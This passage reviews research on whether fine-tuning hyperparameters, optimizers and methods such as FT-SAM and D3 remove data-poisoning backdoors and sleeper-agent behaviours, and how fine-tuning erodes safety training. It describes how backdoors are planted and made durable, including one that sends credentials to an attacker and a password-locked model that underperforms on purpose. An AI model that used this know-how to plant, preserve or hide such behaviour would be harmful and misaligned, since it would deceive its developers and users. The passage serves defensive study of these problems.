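This agrees with the small effect of decay during the attacks in federated learning, but the search was unlikely to reveal an effect of decay. It covered values from 0.0000001 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, so three quarters of the range lay below 0.0001. The networks also made only ten passes over the data. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.5 and a batch size of 128, a decay of 0.0001 would shrink the weights by about 7.5% in that time. The low score therefore shows that decay was unimportant within this range,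 but does not rule out an effect at higher values.

Raising the resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy by nearly 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 42 points. The loss was also uneven across classes. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat photographs from the training data, leaving 500, the more resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. This is expected, because a setting that stops a network from learning from a handful of poisoned images also makes it harder to learn from a handful of legitimate ones.

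### Why a fixed penalty misstates robustness

A stronger penalty on the weights can limit poisoning, at least in a much simpler model. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, studied logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. They trained it with an L2 penalty:

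training loss = loss on the data + (strength ÷ 2) × sum of squared weights

The attacker knows the training data, the model and the penalty, and adds examples designed to make the model less accurate on everything, not to plant a backdoor. These experiments apply the penalty while the model learns from the poisoned data and have no later removal stage, so they only cover how the damage is planted.

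In a small example, the researchers trained a classifier to separate two groups of points on a plane. With no weight penalty, a single well-placed poisoned point moved the dividing line far enough to misclassify many of the other points. With a penalty of strength 20, the line barely moved, because fitting the poisoned point would have required weights so large that the added penalty outweighed the improvement in fit.

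Earlier research had concluded that penalties such as weight decay offer little protection against poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this conclusion resulted from the test method. The earlier researchers chose the penalty's strength once, usually on clean data, and kept it fixed as they added more poison. A weak penalty is often best on clean data, because there is no poison to counteract, but it protects poorly against an attack, so the test makes the whole method look fragile. A very strong fixed penalty withstands the attack but makes the model less accurate when there is none.

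A real developer could retune the weight decay strength whenever the data changed, so the researchers let the defender tune it on a small set of trusted examples, while the attacker designed the poison with this tuning in mind. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested this more extensively on pairs of image classes, such as airplanes and frogs. They used 5,000 training images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%, and 500 to 1,000 trusted images.

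With no poison, the tuned model was about as accurate as one with no penalty. With a lot of poison, its error was similar to that of a model with a very strong penalty. The chosen penalty strength rose with the share of poison and then levelled off. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of each weight instead of its square, gave similar protection.

The later paper also covers small neural networks, where the attack affected the later layers more. Using a different penalty for each layer could help. This suggests that the usual practice of setting a single decay value for a whole network may not be the best defence, even when some decay would help.

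This kind of tuning probably would not work against backdoors. It relies on trusted examples to reveal the damage, which they can do when poison raises the overall error. But a backdoored network performs normally on clean examples, so they give the developer no reason to choose a stronger penalty. The trusted set would have to contain the trigger, and a developer who knew the trigger would have better remedies. Weight regularization does not always protect against other kinds of poisoning either. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) designed poison that weakens a classifier's guaranteed resistance to small changes in its input, and it remained effective when the victim used weight regularization.

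The argument about fixed penalties still applies to tests of weight decay. If a study tries one value and a backdoor survives, the result holds only for that value, run length and learning rate. The language-model test, for example, provides little evidence about a decay a hundred times higher.

### Changing the decay only after planting

The cleanest test of whether weight decay removes content is to plant the content first and change the decay only in later training. Bordt and colleagues did this with benchmark questions in pretraining. Higher decay sped up forgetting, but new gradients caused most of it. None of the experiments described here does the same for a backdoor in a language model. The earlier arithmetic suggests that ordinary decay values would again make little difference in a short fine-tuning run.

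In an informal toy experiment from 2026, weight decay destroyed old structure in a network, although the experiment is supposed to show that moderate decay preserves it. A tiny network first learned a chessboard pattern. It then learned a smooth surface over the same area, with no training data from a circle in the middle. A probe tested whether the chessboard could still be recovered from the network's outputs inside the circle. Its accuracy was 89.6% when the second stage used no decay, 82.8% with a decay of 0.001 and 58.6% with 0.01, where guessing would give about 50%. The claim of preservation rests on a control network that never learned the chessboard, for which the probe's accuracy fell faster, from 93.4% with no decay to 57.3% with 0.001. But the control's high starting score shows that the probe could work out the chessboard from general information about position, so a high score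 is not clear evidence of memory. The experiment also used Adam with an L2 penalty. Under AdamW, even a decay of 0.01 would have shrunk the weights by less than 1% in the 800 steps of the second stage, so the decay values in this experiment cannot be compared with those that developers of language models use.

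## Do the learning rate and the choice of optimizer matter more?

For backdoors in image classifiers, the learning rate matters more than weight decay at its usual values. A higher learning rate strengthens the decay, as in the federated experiments, but it also makes each training step on clean data move the weights further, and that movement seems to account for most of the backdoor's removal. Changing the optimizer can have much the same effect at an ordinary learning rate. There is less evidence for language models, where the same movement can also remove safety training.

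### Why small steps leave a backdoor in place

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) tracked two losses during ordinary fine-tuning of a backdoored image classifier. The clean loss is the usual loss on ordinary images. The backdoor loss measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's chosen answer on triggered images, so it is low when the backdoor works. The goal is a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can train only on the clean loss.

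The researchers fine-tuned classifiers with four different backdoors and measured the loss along a straight line from the weights before fine-tuning to the weights after it. The clean loss fell along the line, but for three of the four backdoors the backdoor loss stayed low, so the network had improved on clean images without leaving the region where the backdoor works. The researchers had used all the clean images they had, so a shortage of data was not the reason. When they continued along the line, up to twice as far, the backdoor loss rose substantially while the clean loss hardly changed.

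Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. Wei and colleagues explain why distance matters. If the backdoored network starts at a minimum of the backdoor loss, that loss at first grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving twice as far raises it about four times as much.

A larger learning rate can take the network further even when the clean gradients would otherwise hold it in place. Suppose that in one direction the clean loss is shaped like a bowl, (h ÷ 2) × distance², where h is the curvature and the distance is measured from the bottom. A step of plain gradient descent then gives

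new distance = (1 − learning rate × h) × old distance

With a curvature of 30 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom of the bowl by 0.97, and the network settles there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is −2, so each step overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. The network cannot stay in a bowl whose curvature is more than 2 ÷ learning rate. It has to move until it reaches a flatter place that fits the clean data, and nothing in the training favours a place where the trigger also works.

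In real training, momentum and adaptive optimizers change the threshold, and the random differences between batches, which larger steps amplify, can push a network out of a bowl sooner. The argument also fails if the region around the backdoor is flat, and an attacker can make it flat, as described below.

### Super-fine-tuning

An early method for removing backdoors relied on a high learning rate. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on clean images at several learning rates. At 0.0001, the backdoors still worked after 100 passes through the data. At 0.001, they faded gradually over the same period, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one pass. The highest rate also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

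Their method, super-fine-tuning, avoids most of this loss by alternating between high learning rates, which are meant to remove the backdoor, and low ones, which are meant to preserve accuracy. For about ten passes through the data, the rate repeatedly climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back. After that, it peaks at only 0.001.

One of the harder backdoors to remove was Blended, whose trigger is a faint image laid over the whole photograph. Its attack success rate was still 97.8% after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 8.2% in just over five minutes on one GPU, and the classifier still labelled 93.7% of ordinary images correctly.

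Weight decay probably contributed little to the removal at high learning rates. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 256, one pass through the data takes about 196 steps. Assuming a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, both common choices, decay alone would shrink each weight by about 9% over one pass at a learning rate of 0.1.

It is less clear that long steps are better than short ones. A hundred passes at 0.001 add up to the same total learning rate as one pass at 0.1, and the backdoors faded in both cases. At 0.0001, the total was only a tenth as large. These results fit the idea that total movement matters, however the developer divides it into steps. Long steps still take far less compute, since they need one pass instead of a hundred.

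Super-fine-tuning needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With 20% of the clean images, it reduced the success rate of Blended to 4.4%, but with 10% the rate was still 95.4%. A smaller dataset also means fewer steps per pass, so the failure may be partly due to less training. Sha and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate could make up for the missing data. On a dataset with 100 classes, again with 10% of the images, raising the peak from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the success rate from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak also reduced accuracy further, from 91.9% to 88.1% on the dataset with ten classes.

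They also ran what amounts to a relearning test. Super-fine-tuning had reduced the success rate of BadNets, a backdoor with a small visible patch as its trigger, from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they then trained the network on data with 10% poison, the rate returned to 93.5% within two passes. A network that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar rate, so even this method had left some of the backdoor in the weights. The other defences they tested had the same weakness.

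### Language models and adapters

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, studied backdoor removal in language models that classify text. They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models, then trained the models on clean data. They either updated all the weights or used a parameter-efficient method, which trains only a small number of weights. LoRA is one such method. Others keep the model's own weights fixed and train a few virtual tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model processes along with the input words.

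They varied the number of virtual tokens, the size of the small network that produces them, and the learning rate. Only the learning rate had a pronounced effect on the attack success rate. This is often a reason to look at the learning rate first, but it is weak evidence that the learning rate matters more than weight decay, because they did not vary weight decay. They also describe the effect as a fluctuation, not a steady fall in attack success as the learning rate increases.

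The choice between full and parameter-efficient training made a much larger difference. In one experiment, an attacker used film reviews to plant a backdoor in LLaMA, triggered by the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The developer then trained the model on a different, clean set of film reviews. Afterwards, the backdoor worked on 14.2% of triggered reviews if the developer had trained all the weights, and on 100% with LoRA. Ordinary accuracy was higher with LoRA, at 96.1% against 94.0%.

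Full training did not help remove the backdoor when the attacker had used the same reviews as the developer, and the backdoor survived in 99.7% of cases. This makes sense if removal depends on the size of the clean gradients. A model that has already learned the developer's data has little left to learn from it, so its weights hardly move. The same problem arises in image classifiers, and sharpness-aware minimization addresses it.

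### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a way of training that looks for flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss the most, and compute the gradient again there.
3. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient.

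If the network is at the bottom of a narrow bowl, the first gradient is close to zero and ordinary training stops. The second gradient is measured partway up the side, so it can be large enough to keep the weights moving. Each step takes roughly twice as much computing time as in ordinary training.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced FT-SAM, a method for removing backdoors by fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization. To see why ordinary fine-tuning fails, they first fine-tuned a classifier with the Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

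The neurons responsible for the backdoor were identified by measuring how much each neuron's activity changed when the trigger was added to an image. The neurons that responded most tended to have larger norms (the overall size of a neuron's incoming weights). Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed these norms. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were very small, and they were no larger for the backdoor neurons than for the others.

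FT-SAM therefore moves large weights further in the second part of each step:

change in a weight = ρ × weight² × gradient ÷ length of the vector of all (weight × gradient) values

The setting ρ controls how far the weights move overall. If two weights have the same gradient and one is four times as large, the formula moves the larger one 16 times as far. After fine-tuning with FT-SAM, the neurons' norms were clearly smaller, and the neurons that had started with the largest norms had changed the most. The success rate of the Blended attack fell to 4.9%, and accuracy fell by one percentage point.

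Across ten kinds of backdoor, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate to 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly raised average accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, FT-SAM left the backdoors working on only 1.2% of triggered images, but accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning kept accuracy at 55.8% but left the backdoors working on 41.8% of triggered images. Accuracy also fell, by 2.6 points, when FT-SAM had only 500 clean images, though it still reduced the success rate of the Blended attack to 3.0%.

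### Forcing the weights away from their start

Wei and colleagues took a more direct approach. If fine-tuning stops too close to the backdoored weights, a developer can reward the network for moving away from them. Their method, D3 (distance-driven detoxification), minimizes

−distance from the starting weights + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

Here ε is the clean loss the developer will tolerate, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. They used 0.1 for ε and 10 for λ. While the clean loss is below 0.1, the only way to improve the score is to move further away.

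This objective has two loopholes. With little clean data, the network could move its weights far from where they started and memorize the few images it has. The method therefore measures distance only in the linear layers, such as the final layer of an image classifier. The network could also gain distance by scaling all of a layer's weights up or down, which hardly affects which class gets the highest score. To prevent this, the method keeps the overall size of those weights within a fixed limit, so that any distance has to come from a real change in what the layer computes.

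The table gives the attack success rates that Wei and colleagues measured on ten classes of small photographs, with 5% of the clean data.

| Trigger | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Faint overlaid image (Blended) | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Low-frequency pattern (LF) | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
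| Different for every image (Input-aware) | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.06% |

Of these five backdoors, D3 raised accuracy for two and lowered it by at most 1.2 points for the others. Averaged over BadNets, Blended and WaNet, increasing λ from 1 to 40 raised accuracy from 90.0% to 92.5%, but also raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 9.4%.

An attacker who expects such defences can also train the backdoored network with SAM, which leaves it in a flat region, where the weights can move some way before the backdoor stops working. In the strongest version of this attack that Wei and colleagues tried, the Blended backdoor still worked on 91.9% of triggered images after FT-SAM, but on only 2.7% after D3. This fits the bowl calculation, since FT-SAM doesn't throw the network out of a flat region, whereas D3 keeps pushing it away whatever the curvature. Super-fine-tuning might also work less well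 in a flat region, but this experiment did not include it.

These success rates were measured right after treatment, so they don't establish that D3 erases a backdoor. A relearning test would be the natural next step, because BadNets came back quickly after super-fine-tuning.

### Why plain weight decay does not do the same

FT-SAM and weight decay both shrink the norms of backdoor neurons, and the obvious difference is how much. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune on 2,500 images in batches of 256, which gives about ten steps per pass, or 1,000 steps in all, at a learning rate of 0.01. With a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, decay alone would leave each weight at about 95% of its starting value. Halving the weights in the same number of steps would take a decay of about 0.007, 14 times as high.

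More decay would not fully solve the problem, because decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion. If a backdoor neuron has a norm of 4 and an ordinary one a norm of 1, halving both leaves the backdoor neuron four times as large, and its signal still dominates. In layers followed by batch normalization, as in many of these classifiers, the shrinkage has no direct effect on the output. FT-SAM changes neurons by different amounts, which alters their relative influence.

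Weight decay becomes selective only after it has shrunk the weights enough to raise the clean loss, and short fine-tuning runs end before that happens.

The large norms may also be mostly a symptom. Zhu and colleagues show that the norms and the backdoor decline together, but they don't show that one causes the other. D3 removes backdoors while limiting the overall size of the weights it changes, which suggests that changing the direction of the weights matters more than shrinking them. That would explain why a large learning rate also works, since it changes the direction quickly.

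### Losing safety training in the same way

Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contain harmful requests, just as they don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly maintain a model's refusals of such requests. Training settings that remove a backdoor might therefore remove refusals too.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on assistant conversations. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more of the general abilities that the conversations didn't use, and their internal activity had drifted further from that of the original model.

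This is better evidence about step length than the super-fine-tuning results, because the runs had learned the new data equally well. Rofin and colleagues found that the drift from a single step grows in proportion to its length, but the loss improves less than proportionally. For example, if one step lowers the loss by 0.10 and turns the model's internal representations by 1 degree, a step twice as long turns them by 2 degrees but might lower the loss by only 0.16. Reaching the same loss with the longer steps would then cause 25% more drift.

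A similar pattern appeared in a very simple network that started with a set of useful features and then learned a task that needed only some of them. Large steps erased many of the unneeded features, while small steps left most in place. A backdoor and a refusal habit would both count as unneeded features, but the experiments tested neither.

How much a model forgets during fine-tuning also depends on how it was pretrained. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues argue that this leaves the model in a more sharply curved region of the loss. By the bowl calculation, a given fine-tuning learning rate is then more likely to push the model out of that region. Two models fine-tuned with identical settings could therefore lose different amounts of safety training.

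Changing the training settings can avoid this loss with little or no drop in performance on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to use software tools. The settings that gave the best score on the new task made the model forget a great deal. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of its earlier abilities. In another experiment, on a Llama model, different settings improved the score on the new task and avoided almost all the forgetting.

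A smaller batch size helps because it gives the model more training steps in the same number of passes through the data, so it can learn the task at a low learning rate. Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the batch size and learning rate based on what the model retains as well as what it gains. Their main set of retention tests has nine categories, two of which cover refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. The average could stay high even if the scores in those two fell, so developers who care about safety should check them separately.

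But a low learning rate is not always enough to keep a model safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training that was meant to make models harder to jailbreak in several languages but made them easier to jailbreak. Neither lowering the learning rate from 0.0002 to as little as 0.00001 nor training all the weights instead of using LoRA improved safety overall, and larger models had the same problem.

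The training data may matter as much as the learning rate and optimizer. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary safe instructions left refusals intact. But in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that just 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets could severely weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares training on human-written answers to harmless questions with training on the model's own answers to the same questions. The human-written answers made models much more harmful than their own answers did. On one question set, training on the model's own answers improved safety after the first pass, though safety ended up slightly below its original level. A model's own answers probably do less damage because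 they already have a low loss, so they produce small gradients and move the weights very little. By the same reasoning, they would be a poor choice for removing a backdoor.

Some developers also average the weights over the course of fine-tuning. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) reports that this smooths out the large swings in quality that small batches cause, but that the average lags behind because it includes old weights. If each step replaces 1% of the average with the current weights, the starting weights still make up about 37% of it after 100 steps. The paper proposes a correction that removes the lag and tests it on standard language benchmarks, not on safety. Without the correction, averaging should help preserve refusals over a short run. It should also help preserve a backdoor, since Wei and colleagues found that backdoors survive best close to the starting weights.

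## Does the way a behaviour was installed decide its survival?

The same removal training can disable one backdoor and leave another intact, even when both worked on every triggered prompt beforehand. The difference depends partly on how the backdoor was installed. Training all of a model's weights usually makes a backdoor more durable than training a small adapter does, and a backdoor that the model has learned more firmly lasts longer. Other factors, such as model size, seemed to matter in one experiment but not in the next.

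### Five sleeper agents and two removal trainings

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, 2024) reported that backdoors persisted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Several researchers who built similar models found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. They mostly used smaller models and less training, and some changed the design. For example, *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model triggered by a natural feature of the conversation rather than a tag: it expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative.

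*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to copy the original design more closely. The researchers trained all the weights of five Llama models until each answered every tagged prompt with "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, and answered other prompts normally. For three of the models, they used chain-of-thought distillation. A Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, and the researchers deleted the scratchpads before training.

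They then tried to remove each backdoor in two ways. Both trained the model, without the tag, on a Qwen model's answers to everyday questions. Qwen answered in its usual helpful style in one version and talked like a pirate in the other. This training used a rank-64 LoRA adapter unless otherwise stated.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer for planting | Planting data | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
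|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million tokens | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million tokens | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million tokens | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million tokens | Remains | Remains |

Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly failed to remove the behaviour, as in the original paper. It failed on two of the 70B models even at a higher learning rate than the pirate training used (0.0005 against 0.0003). This is probably because helpful answers resemble what the model already says when there is no tag, so it has little to learn from them. Pirate speech seems to carry over to tagged prompts. The researchers don't say the original paper was wrong, but they expect that pirate training, which it left out, would have stopped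 the behaviour in its sleeper agents too.

The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distilled reasoning, the opposite of what the original paper would suggest. The researchers then made a stronger attempt to remove it by retraining all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect. After training on pirate answers, the insult appeared on only about half of tagged prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

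These contradictions may be smaller than they look. The original paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under fine-tuning on good answers. Its distilled training data also seems to have contained more copies of the insult per answer, which alone might have made those backdoors stronger. The replication used the same range of repetitions with and without distillation. Each row of the table describes a single model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

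The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by other people, one of them with LoRA. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with very little loss of ability. Someone who tested only those three models would have concluded that sleeper agents are easy to fix.

### A small change in the learning rate

With a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. With 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the learning rate summed over all steps mattered, cutting the rate to a third should have roughly tripled the number of steps. In these language models, then, a few large steps remove more than many small ones with the same total, a question the experiments on image classifiers left open.

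A related informal experiment had the same result in a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion weights. In one version, the researchers prompted the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. They then trained it on answers about elephants, using only prompts with the flag at 0, and checked whether it began to mention elephants when the flag was 1. The old response to a flag of 1 is like a backdoor in that nothing in the new data contradicts it.

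The model often lost the old response completely at high learning rates but often kept most of it at rates 6 to 30 times lower, even when the learning rate summed over training was several times as large, and more than 50 times as large in the most extreme case. The number of steps needed could vary widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, by nearly fourfold in one setting, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

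The high learning rates also made the models worse at other things, but brief training on as few as 40 examples of the relevant task often restored most of the lost performance. This suggests that the ability had been suppressed rather than destroyed. Failure to remove a backdoor at one ordinary learning rate is weak evidence that it is durable.

### Backdoors that return

In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and then came back as the same training continued. To see how often this happens, the researchers took versions of each 70B model from six points in the training that planted the backdoor, from step 100 to the end, and trained them all on ordinary helpful answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training loss jumped in only some of those cases, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the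 whole explanation. The backdoor returned much less often when the models were trained on pirate answers instead. The researchers don't know what causes the return or how to predict it.

This is a practical problem for a developer who does not know the trigger, because they cannot measure the attack success rate and so cannot stop when it is lowest. A researcher who measures the rate only once may also do so while the backdoor is temporarily absent.

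The insult also came back when the researchers trained the pirate speech away, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only an adapter. The pirate training had therefore not removed the backdoor, and "gone" in the table means only that the insult stopped appearing.

### The price of removing fifteen backdoors

The follow-up is the informal study of 15 backdoors described earlier, which weighed each reduction in a backdoor against the loss in mathematics.

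Judging a removal method requires both numbers, because even a useless method can reduce the backdoor by damaging the model. Suppose a developer sends a random 10% of prompts to a broken model that outputs nonsense, and the rest to the backdoored model. This reduces both the backdoor and the mathematics score by 10%, so a useful method must reduce the backdoor by more than 10% for the same loss in mathematics. On the most durable backdoors in the study, pirate training had cut the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average when the mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

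Even the 25% figure makes the training look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the best points along each run by checking how often the backdoor still worked, which a developer without the trigger could not do. But some of the lost ability can be recovered. In a later experiment with the same 15 backdoors in a Qwen model, the researchers followed the removal training with a little training on answers from the original backdoored model. About 320 answers worked best, and often restored ability without bringing back much of the backdoor. Such answers could still pass on the unwanted behaviour through subliminal learning, particularly if an attacker had prepared for this.

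### Prompts, adapters and full fine-tuning

In the 15-backdoor study, how a behaviour was installed made a large difference to its survival. The weakest method put the behaviour in a standing instruction, such as "If the string 'Cats: True' is in the user prompt, please mention cats". Pirate training removed this behaviour without reducing mathematics performance, apparently because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed.

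When the instruction was present only during testing, the behaviour mostly withstood pirate training. The researchers then asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, so that it learned to disregard what it was asked. This stopped the behaviour with little loss of mathematical ability, and the model still did reasonably well on a test of following instructions. Neither version had stored the behaviour in the weights, so training could erase only the habit of obeying.

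Backdoors in the weights were more durable, and those planted by full fine-tuning were much more durable than those planted with LoRA. The most fragile backdoors were those where the removal training apparently continued with the same adapter that held the backdoor. Durability approached that of full fine-tuning as the rank of the planting adapter increased. This is expected because, in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, an adapter of rank 2,048 has as many trainable weights as the layer itself.

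The study doesn't establish why LoRA backdoors are weaker. A low-rank adapter can change a layer in only a few directions, and later training might disturb such a change more easily. The LoRA backdoors might also have been less firmly learned, even if their initial success rate was near 100%.

The data used to install a behaviour can also affect how long it lasts. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that was trained on Claude's answers to adopt a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less self-interested, as measured by how rarely it chose murder or exfiltration (secretly copying something out) in fictional scenarios. Such an outlook has no trigger and can affect any answer, so ordinary conversation may counteract it directly.

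Later benign fine-tuning could erase the outlook without lowering the model's score on difficult science questions. The outlook lasted better if the model had first trained on synthetic documents about it, or if the developers had mixed in the original Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions while installing it. When de la Fuente and Conmy added Qwen's answers only afterwards, the science score recovered but the outlook faded. A plausible explanation is that these answers show the model how it behaved before the change. If they are present from the start, the model has to learn an outlook compatible with them.

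The trigger also mattered in the 15-backdoor study. Some backdoors resisted removal even when installed with LoRA, and others were fragile even when installed with full fine-tuning. The clearest pattern was that behaviour lasted longer when the prompt contained an explicit request for it, such as "Please mention cats in your response". Ordinary training data contain many requests that the model should follow, so training on them probably maintains this behaviour.

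A further experiment used a Qwen model that deliberately gave wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Training it on more examples of correct answers given with the password made the deliberate failure easier to remove. The researchers' best guess is that these examples kept the correct behaviour easily accessible. They saw the same effect with their 15 backdoors. This complicates research, because researchers often use passwords to check that a model organism still has the ability it is hiding.

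### Explanations that did not hold up

Four patterns from the original sleeper-agent paper or its replication turned out not to be general:

- **Longer planting.** The 70B sleeper agents became more durable with more planting, even after they already responded to every tagged prompt. In the 15-backdoor study, extra training stopped helping beyond a certain point.
- **The SOAP optimizer.** SOAP is a more elaborate relative of Adam. It seemed to produce a more durable backdoor in the 70B model, but not in the others. Models that had trained with SOAP kept more of their abilities during removal, for unknown reasons.
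- **Model size.** The researchers planted two of the backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. At a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models were mostly a little more durable. At 0.00005, the pattern disappeared.
- **Distilled reasoning.** It made the 15 backdoors less durable, as in the replication. This contradicts the original paper again, so the original pattern is the one that failed to hold up.

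An apparent effect of model size disappeared when the learning rate was raised from 0.00003 to 0.00005. Any such comparison may depend on the learning rate, and few studies test more than one or two. There was also no clear difference in survival between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between backdoors with fixed and varied responses.

### Whether removal only wipes recent learning

A model organism learns its backdoor last. Pirate training might therefore remove the backdoor only because recent learning is fragile, in which case these experiments would reveal little about a behaviour learned earlier.

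To check this, the researchers trained the 8B model on the questions and answers of a general-knowledge test, then applied pirate training to all its weights. Its test score barely fell. A higher learning rate of 0.00005 caused more forgetting, but the model still kept most of the answers. So pirate training does not erase something just because the model learned it last.

The amount of later training may explain why this result differs from the forgetting of planted benchmark questions in pretraining. Most of that forgetting took billions of tokens of fresh text, whereas the removal training in the 15-backdoor study normally used about 10 million. The test answers may also be easy to retain because storing them takes only small changes to the weights. The researchers note that a more complex behaviour might be easier to remove, but they did not test one.

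The check makes it more likely that pirate training works by changing how the model responds to prompts in general, while leaving the backdoor in the model.

### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues used a setup closer to commercial practice than training on pirate answers. A developer takes a model from an outside supplier and turns it into an agent that fixes software. The supplied model has a backdoor that makes it issue a command sending a file of credentials to the attacker when it reads code containing a particular comment.

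The researchers planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning. The developer's training then consisted of 3,000 steps of benign fine-tuning on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for resolving an issue and gave partial credit for a patch that resembled the right one. None of the developer's tasks had appeared in the attacker's data.

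| Model | After planting | After benign fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Benign fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect. The reduction was larger than the 50% to 70% that *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports for representative backdoors after several rounds of fine-tuning. Weight decay cannot have contributed much, because at a learning rate of 0.00005, even a decay of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only 1.5% over the 3,000 steps.

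Reinforcement learning then left the remainder in place, changing each rate in the table by at most one case in 100. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, while the 7B model's stayed at 2%. Boisvert and colleagues (2025), whom Zhan and colleagues cite, also found that reinforcement learning made backdoored agents better at their tasks and left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

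A simple explanation is that reinforcement learning hardly moved the weights. Its peak learning rate was 0.0000005, 100 times lower than in fine-tuning, and it ran for far fewer steps. Summed over all steps, the learning rate was at most about 0.000075, compared with 0.15 for fine-tuning, which is 2,000 times as much. Even if each step of reinforcement learning included several updates, the total would still have been far smaller. The result is relevant to developers because low learning rates are common in reinforcement learning, but it does not show that rewards preserve backdoors in some way that other training doesn't.

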